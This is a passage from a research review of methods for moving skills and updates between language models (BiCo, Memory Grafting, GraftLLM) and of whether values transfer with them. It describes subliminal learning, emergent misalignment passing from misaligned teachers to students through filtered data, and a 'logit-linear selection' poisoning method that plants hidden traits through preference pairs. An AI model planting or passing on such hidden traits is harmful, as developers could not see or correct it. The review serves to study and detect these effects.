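Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, translate the whole update instead of filtering it. Their method, BiCo, follows from how training changes a layer. Let x be the row of activations entering the layer, and g the row of numbers that describes how the error responds to each of the layer's outputs. In ordinary gradient descent, one step of training changes the weights by

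−η gᵀx

where η is the step size. The full update is the sum of many such steps. Every entry in it therefore belongs to one output and one input, and a translation has to match both.

BiCo needs a small set of examples and no training of the host:

1. Run the examples through the donor's and the host's original checkpoints, and record x and g at every layer.
2. Find the rotation or reflection R_in that brings the donor's activations closest to the host's.
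3. Find R_out in the same way from the two models' values of g.
4. Translate the donor's update U and add it to the host:

translated update = R_outᵀ U R_in

In the two-neuron example, A's update to the output weights is U = (1, 0). A's neurons carry (p, q) and B's carry (q, p), so R_in swaps the two entries. R_out is 1 because there is only one output. The translated update is (0, 1), which strengthens p in B, as U does in A. Unlike reordering, a rotation can also spread the effect of one neuron across several.

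Son and colleagues tested the method on two CLIP models with the same architecture but different pre-training data. The table gives average accuracy on eight image tasks. GradFix and BiCo both used five examples per class.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unmodified host | 62.2% |
| Donor's update added unchanged | 54.2% |
| Reordering neurons only (TransFusion) | 63.7% |
| GradFix | 70.8% |
| BiCo | 80.0% |
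| Full fine-tuning of the host | 92.9% |

Reordering neurons recovered very little, so these models differ by more than the order of their neurons. Both halves of BiCo's translation contributed in a related test with 100 examples, where translating only the input side gave 61.2%, only the output side 70.5%, and both sides 79.7%.

BiCo also worked between models of different sizes. When the team moved updates to a CLIP model with more and wider layers, its average accuracy reached 83.2%. The team reports a gain of 12.9 points, but the unmodified host's eight scores average 73.0%, not the stated 70.3%, so the gain is actually about 10 points.

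Their language experiment moved updates from T5-3B to the smaller T5-Large. They used only the part of each model that processes input text, and trained a simple classifier on its activations. The translated update raised average accuracy from 54.7% to 67.0% with 50 examples and from 71.1% to 76.1% with 200, so it helped less when the classifier had more data. Neither BiCo's experiments nor GradFix's involved a model holding a conversation, and Son and colleagues reported no test of values or safety.

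The choice of examples used to fit the translation could matter a great deal for values. In another image experiment, BiCo reached 76.5% with randomly chosen examples but only 66.0% when all the examples came from one class. A translation fitted to mathematics problems may be similarly unreliable for the activations that moral questions produce. If the donor's update also contained an accidental shift in values, the translation might transfer the mathematical skill accurately but distort the shift. This would probably make the host's preferences less consistent rather than more like the donor's.

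### Storing a donor's representations in a lookup table

Cheng, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Grafting*, avoid matching weights by storing the donor's activations. They run each of three million common phrases, two to four tokens long, through a donor such as Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and save in a table the activations at the phrase's last token. Each host layer that uses such a table needs about 12 gigabytes to store it.

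The host is a new model, trained from scratch with access to the donor's table, whose entries never change. At each token, the host looks up the longest stored phrase that ends there. A small set of trained weights converts the stored activations to the host's format and controls how strongly they affect the host's own activations. If the table has no matching phrase, the host uses a second table that it learns during training.

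A host with 2.8 billion trainable weights and a grafted table averaged 53.9% on nine tests of reading, common sense and general knowledge. An otherwise similar model that learned its whole table scored 52.4%, and one without a table scored 52.0%. In a smaller host, the size of the gain depended on the donor. The model scored 45.6% without a table, 45.8% with a graft from GLM, the lowest of the grafted versions, and 47.0% with one from Qwen, the highest.

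Cheng and colleagues also found that the host's activations came to resemble those of Qwen's deeper layers, and that the resemblance appeared at earlier host layers than it did without the graft. They measured this with CKA, which compares how two models group inputs. High CKA is weak evidence of shared values, because two models can group moral questions in the same way and answer them differently. Son and colleagues found high CKA even between image models pre-trained separately.

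Cheng and colleagues tested only capabilities. A table of phrases up to four tokens long seems unlikely to transfer a donor's refusals, since refusing usually depends on the whole request. It could more easily transfer associations, such as a favorable or unfavorable view of a person or group named in the table. The team has already trained otherwise identical hosts with tables from three different donors. Asking those hosts for opinions about these people and groups would show whether each leans towards its donor's views.

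## Distilling one model's knowledge into another, and the traits that come with it

Distillation works between models whose weights don't match because the host model is trained on text that the donor model generates. Du and colleagues' version, GraftLLM, produces detachable packages called SkillPacks. The generated text may also pass on the donor's preferences, sometimes in a form that no reader would notice.

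### How GraftLLM makes a SkillPack

The hosts in the main experiment were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The donors were four much larger models from the Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect prompts from public datasets and have the donors answer each one several times.
2. Fine-tune all of the host's weights on the answers.
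3. Train the host further with DPO on pairs of answers, one better and one worse, both from the same donor.
4. Subtract the host's original weights from its new ones to get the update.
5. Compress the update into a SkillPack.

The team did this separately for four kinds of task, using 94,539 answers and 64,128 pairs in all.

To compress a matrix in the update, they use singular value decomposition, which rewrites it as a sum of simple patterns:

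update = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each pattern is the product of a column of numbers, u, and a row, vᵀ. Its strength is σ, and the strongest pattern comes first. Truncation keeps the first k patterns and drops the rest. For feed-forward matrices, the team chooses k so that the kept patterns account for a share β of the total squared strength:

σ₁² + … + σₖ² = β × (the sum of all the σ²)

Suppose a matrix has four patterns with strengths of 6, 3, 2 and 1. Their squares add up to 50, and the first two contribute 45, so a β of 0.9 keeps two patterns.

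The team then stores the remaining numbers with fewer bits, choosing the rounding that changes each layer's output least on sample text. The table lists the settings. The token tables convert tokens into activations at the start of the model and activations into predictions at the end.

| Part of the update | What the pack keeps | Bits per number | Size compared with the original part |
|---|---|---|---|
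| Token tables | The largest half of the changes | 4 | 12.5% |
| Attention matrices | 1,000 patterns | 8 for the strongest 20, 2 for the rest | 5.6% |
| Feed-forward matrices | 1,400 patterns | 8 for the strongest 20, 3 for the next 180, 2 for the rest | 5.4% |

Most of the saving in storage comes from the rounding. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, keeping 1,000 patterns only halves the count of numbers to store, while rounding each number from the usual 16 bits to 2 cuts the space it takes up by a factor of eight.

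To run the model, a router decides which pack to add:

new weights = host weights + R(pack 1) + R(pack 2) + … + R(pack n)

R returns the unpacked update if the router selects that pack, and zero otherwise. The router usually selects only one pack. It can be a small trained network that reads the input, or a fixed list that assigns each type of task to a pack.

### What the packs gained and what compression cost

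The table gives average scores on ten benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction-following. FuseChat-3 trains a single model on all the donors' answers at once, while PCB-Merging trains separate models and then merges them.

| Host | Unmodified | PCB-Merging | FuseChat-3 | GraftLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7 | 53.8 | 55.2 | 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.0 | 61.4 | 62.0 | 63.2 |

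GraftLLM's lead over FuseChat-3 is small, and the test favored GraftLLM. Du and colleagues used the fixed list here, so the system was always given the task type in advance. Where distillation had made the host worse at a task, they used the unmodified host's score instead.

Much of the gain over the unmodified hosts also comes from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares the model's answers with its own. Llama's score rose from 28.3 to 64.8, which accounts for half of its total improvement, and the benchmark accounts for two-thirds of Qwen's. A high score means that another model rates the answers highly, and step 3 trains for much the same thing.

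At 10% of the host's size, packs kept nearly all of the performance gained from training. At 5%, they lost more on harder tasks, and the losses were larger after preference training than after supervised fine-tuning. One possible reason is that the team ran DPO with a learning rate about a sixth of the one used for fine-tuning, so DPO probably made smaller changes. Truncation drops the weakest patterns first. If that is right, heavy compression would remove values learned from preference pairs before knowledge learned from the answers. Du and colleagues measured only task performance, so this remains a guess.

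The skill added by their mathematics pack is mostly in its feed-forward part. Removing that part lowered Llama's average on two mathematics tests from 72.1 to 68.7, barely above the unmodified host's 68.3, while removing the attention part lowered it only to 70.7. Zong and colleagues found that refusals also depend mainly on the feed-forward matrices.

### What the preference stage may import

To decide which answer in each pair was better, Du and colleagues used fixed rules for mathematics and coding. For instructions and conversation, they used a reward model called ArmoRM, a language model adapted to give scores. ArmoRM rates answers on 19 qualities, including honesty, verbosity and safety, according to *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025). The preference stage therefore teaches the host, by design, the values that ArmoRM rewards.

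ArmoRM may also have leanings that nobody chose. According to *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), its developers started from a reward model based on Llama 3 8B, kept those weights fixed and trained only a final layer to produce the ratings. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that reward models keep some of the values of the language model they are built on. The researchers used reward models to score every word in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models based on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, like "success", and models based on Gemma to words about relationships, like "friends". In one pair that the same developer trained on the same preference data, the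 Llama version scored "Freedom" highest and the Gemma version "Love".

More preference data narrowed this gap. When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models, they needed roughly 100,000 preference pairs to remove most of the difference between Llama and Gemma. Another developer's reward models, trained with a method that preserves more of the original language model, still differed markedly after more than 630,000 pairs.

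Whether such a leaning reaches the host depends on the pairs. Both answers in a GraftLLM pair come from the same donor, so ArmoRM can't simply favor one donor's style over another's. But if the donor wrote one answer that recommends independence and another that recommends staying close to family, ArmoRM can still favor the first. Bhatia and colleagues found that most pairs in standard preference data differ more in style than in stance, so the effect on any one opinion is probably small.

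A judge can pass on a preference through pairs that seem unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5 7B write five number sequences for each prompt, and used a second copy of the model as the judge. They calculated how much more probable each sequence became when they told the judge that it loved cats, then labeled the sequence with the largest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected. After DPO on these labels, the first copy's preference for cats was 5.5 points higher than a control's. With the labels swapped, it was 7.9 points lower. The effect was weak for pandas.

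Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar effect when a judge model scores a student model's answers during reinforcement learning. The judge's favorite animal influenced the student in 17 of 48 combinations of student, judge, type of text and pair of animals. The effects were tiny. In their illustrative example, the relative likelihood of the two animals' names changed by about 7%. They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family.

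ArmoRM, the judge, is based on Llama 3 8B, and one of the two GraftLLM hosts is the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. Lin and colleagues successfully transferred a post-training update between these two Llama models, so their weights must be fairly compatible. A hidden influence from the judge is therefore more plausible in the Llama host than in the Qwen host, though no one has looked for it in either.

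### The detoxification test

Du and colleagues include one test related to values, but its SkillPack came from knowledge editing rather than distillation. Knowledge editing changes selected weights to alter how a model responds to particular inputs. The researchers took a version of Llama 3 8B that this method had already made safer and compressed the difference between it and the original.

| Model | Attacks resisted | Variations on the attacks resisted | Fluency | Question answering |
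|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 14.8% | 33.0% | 7.89 | 64.83 |
| Best editing method (DINM) | 82.9% | 99.4% | 1.20 | 62.98 |
| SkillPack | 82.8% | 99.1% | 7.89 | 64.83 |

The pack kept almost all of the resistance, so a safety edit can survive compression to a small file. The general scores match the unmodified model's to the last digit, presumably because the team removed the pack before measuring them. If so, they don't show how the pack affects general ability. A user would get both the safety and the fluency only if the router added the pack for every harmful request and left it out for everything else. If the router missed an attack, the unmodified model would respond, and that model resisted 14.8% of attacks.

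The test doesn't measure over-refusal, and Du and colleagues report no other measure of values. Their ten benchmarks can't show whether a host that learned from Gemma's answers also began to express the same opinions as Gemma.

The router could also make a model's values less consistent. In another experiment, the team made separate packs for biomedicine, finance and law. The router sent a question about whether a higher dose would improve "overall return" to the biomedical pack, despite its financial language. If packs carried different values, the same moral problem could get different answers depending on whether the user described it in medical or financial terms. A preference test covering many subjects would then measure a mixture of several models.

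### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning, described by Alex Cloud and colleagues in 2025, is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through training data that seems unrelated to the trait. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in Cloud and colleagues' work, a student model trained on number sequences from an owl-loving teacher came to prefer owls. Students also became misaligned after training on numbers, code or written reasoning from a misaligned teacher.

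Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, used the same design with cats. They told the teacher that it loved cats and asked it to continue lists like 192, 437, 362. They kept only the replies that consisted entirely of numbers in the requested format. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, without the instruction about cats, on 25,800 of the prompts and their replies. When asked for its favorite animal, the copy named the cat 87% of the time if they had trained the smallest possible adapter, but only 3% of the time if they had trained all the weights.

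This difference is surprising, since a small adapter can store less. Penalties that keep the weights close to their starting values also strengthened the transfer, as did more data, as long as the examples were new. Feng and colleagues suggest that all of these conditions favor simple solutions, and that learning to prefer cats is a simpler way to fit the numbers than memorizing them.

GraftLLM trains all the weights before compressing the update, so hidden transfer should be weaker than it would be with an adapter. However, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference once there was enough data. It is unclear whether compression would remove a hidden trait or preserve it, because Feng and colleagues limited the update during training, while Du and colleagues compress it after training.

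### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved that when a student and teacher start from the same weights, training the student on the teacher's outputs moves it in a direction aligned with the teacher, under suitable conditions (as summarized in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026).

A short calculation shows why. Let the student have the weights θ₀ and the teacher θ₀ + u, where u is the small update that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, their outputs differ by about Ju, where J records how sensitive each output is to each weight. One step of training to reduce the squared difference, with step size η, changes the student's weights by

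Δ = η JᵀJu

The part of this change that points towards the teacher is proportional to

u · Δ = η |Ju|²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If the teacher acquired its trait in one small training step, the student's step also reduces the error on the trait or leaves it unchanged.

In an invented example, a student and its teacher both start with two weights, w₁ and w₂, set to 0. The trait depends on w₁, and each model answers number prompts with 2w₁ + w₂. Training the teacher on the trait raises its w₁ to 1, which changes its answer from 0 to 2. The student then trains to match that answer. With a step size of 0.1, its weights change by 0.1 × 2 × (2, 1) = (0.4, 0.2). The increase in w₁ gives the student part of the trait, even though it trained only on numbers.

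Reordering the student's neurons stops a directly transplanted update from working, but it would not stop the trait from transferring through training, because the student adjusts its own weights wherever they are. In a separately trained student, however, the trait might depend on a third weight that number prompts don't use. Training on numbers would then leave the trait unchanged.

Real training takes many steps and usually uses sampled words instead of exact outputs, so the proof helps explain the effect but doesn't guarantee it. The proof also doesn't directly cover the cat experiment, in which the teacher had an extra instruction but no extra training. For that case, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the instruction shifts the teacher's activations in a certain direction and the student learns weights that reproduce the shift. In support of this,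 the traits that transferred best were those that researchers could also produce by adding the direction to the activations.

### How far the effect reaches

The same work tested transfer between model families by training a Qwen student on numbers from an OLMo teacher, and vice versa. None of the three traits clearly transferred in either direction. Qwen named dogs 10.1% of the time before training on numbers from an OLMo teacher with a preference for dogs, and 5.2% afterward.

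Tang and colleagues ran thousands of small experiments to look for weaker effects and found that the effect does not strictly require shared weights. They used models with 160 million to about a billion weights and compared each student with controls that had learned from an ordinary teacher's numbers. The table shows how many students preferred the animal more strongly than every control did and, among those students, the median gain in the probability of naming it. The first four rows are for Pythia, a family of small open models.

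| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial random weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

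Training on numbers from an unrelated teacher can pass a preference to a student, but the effect is usually weak. It was much stronger in a few cases, including a gain of 61 points in one pair of Pythia models that differed in both initial weights and data order. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at ordinary text.

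Part of the signal was simply how often the teacher used each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies. These still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo.

Even with shared weights, the effect is uneven. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect but found it nearly absent in one of the models tested. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used paraphrases of ordinary text instead of numbers, and only two of five animal preferences transferred strongly. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributed the effect to adapters, but the later results with full fine-tuning contradict this. It also found that the preference weakened or disappeared when the system prompt, the standing instruction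 placed before a conversation, differed from the one used in training. A test under the wrong system prompt could therefore miss a trait that users would see.

Most of these experiments involve animals, but other traits transfer too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), training on seemingly unrelated data raised a student model's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%.

### When the teacher is misaligned

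Askin and colleagues tested how emergent misalignment passes from teacher to student. They fine-tuned teachers on harmful answers of one kind, such as bad medical advice. The students were copies of the original, well-behaved model, and learned from the teacher in one of three ways:

- Supervised fine-tuning used the teacher's answers to harmless requests, after another model had filtered out misaligned ones.
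- Off-policy distillation used the same answers but trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token.
- On-policy distillation had the student write its own answers, and the teacher only supplied the probability of each token the student had chosen.

The table shows how often the students of Llama 3.1 8B teachers gave misaligned but coherent answers. The original model did so 6.7% of the time and the teachers 83.3%.

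| Training method | Trained on varied everyday requests | Trained on mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Off-policy distillation | 71.5% | 31.8% |

Filtering the text did not make a misaligned teacher safe to distill from. In on-policy distillation, the student never saw any text the teacher wrote. When the researchers also removed misaligned answers from the student's own writing during training, the result hardly changed.

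The high rates for everyday requests may overstate the hidden transfer, because an answer can pass a filter and still contain slightly bad advice. The results for mathematics are better evidence, since a solution to an equation leaves little room for such advice. A variant in which students matched the teacher's probabilities on the correct solutions supplied with the problems is also better evidence. Those students still gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time, about three times the original rate.

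The teacher determined what kind of misalignment the student acquired, and the training text mostly determined how much. One Qwen3-14B teacher had learned to give bad medical tutoring. Its students were misaligned 52.8% of the time after training on the teacher's own answers, and 51.7% after training on answers from a model that wrote bad sports summaries. When the sports model was the teacher, students were misaligned 16.4% of the time after training on its answers and 12.8% after training on the medical model's.

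All three methods also brought misaligned students back close to the original model's behavior when the students learned from a well-behaved teacher. A developer who suspects that a graft has made a host misaligned could try distilling the original, ungrafted host into it, though this might also remove some of the skill the graft added.

All of these students started from the same checkpoint as their teachers, so the rates in the table can't predict what a misaligned Gemma would pass on to a Llama.

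### Distillation between model families

In GraftLLM's main experiment, every donor was much larger than its host, so none shared the host's starting weights. This difference should block most subliminal learning from the donors' answers. The best estimate from Tang and colleagues is a shift of one or two percentage points in the minority of cases where they saw a clear shift.

The protection is weaker when the host learns from the donor's probabilities as well as its words. Tang and colleagues gave donors a preference for bears and had them supply probabilities for text that different models had written. The preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. The probabilities reveal the preference because a donor that has it rates "bear" as slightly more likely even where the text doesn't mention one. When the researchers removed animal names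 from the calculation, almost nothing transferred from a small Pythia model to a larger one. In experiments by Du and colleagues, hosts that matched the probabilities of donors from other families were more susceptible to the donors' preferences than hosts that learned only from answers.

Ordinary language can also carry a preference from one model family to another, even after filtering. In an experiment that Feng and colleagues call phantom transfer, a teacher model with a preference, such as admiration for the United Kingdom, answers everyday instructions. Researchers delete every answer that mentions the country or that a model flags as hinting at it. Students from other families still pick up the admiration. Later work found traces of it in the remaining answers that people and models can often recognize, so the preference is probably expressed faintly but openly, not in a hidden code.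 GraftLLM's hosts learn from the same kind of ordinary-language answers.

Someone could exploit preference pairs in a similar way. In a method called logit-linear selection, an attacker chooses an instruction, such as "you love owls", and scores each pair in an existing dataset:

w = (log-probability gap with the instruction) − (log-probability gap without it)

The gap is the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. If the instruction raises the gap from 0.5 to 1.5, the score w is 1. The attacker keeps only the pairs with the highest scores. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the selected pairs look unrelated to the instruction but still teach the trait, even to different models. The paper also presents a method for recovering the hidden instruction from the pairs, which developers could use to check a dataset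 before training on it.

The hosts in Du and colleagues' work could learn about values mostly from the plain content of their training examples, though the pairs were not selected to plant a trait. About half of the examples come from datasets of general instructions and conversation. If a donor takes a side when answering a question about immigration or honesty, the host trains directly on that answer, whether or not the two models share weights. Bhatia and colleagues saw models pick up stances from ordinary chat data this way. Distilling from a different model family wouldn't prevent this, and neither would removing only harmful text.

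GraftLLM would make this easy to measure. Researchers could give the same prompts to Gemma, Qwen and the host, then make a pack from each model's answers, with the host's pack as a control. If the Gemma and Qwen packs each moved the host's preferences towards those of their donor, that would be evidence that values had transferred. To separate hidden from open transfer, researchers could then remove every answer that expresses an opinion and retrain the packs.
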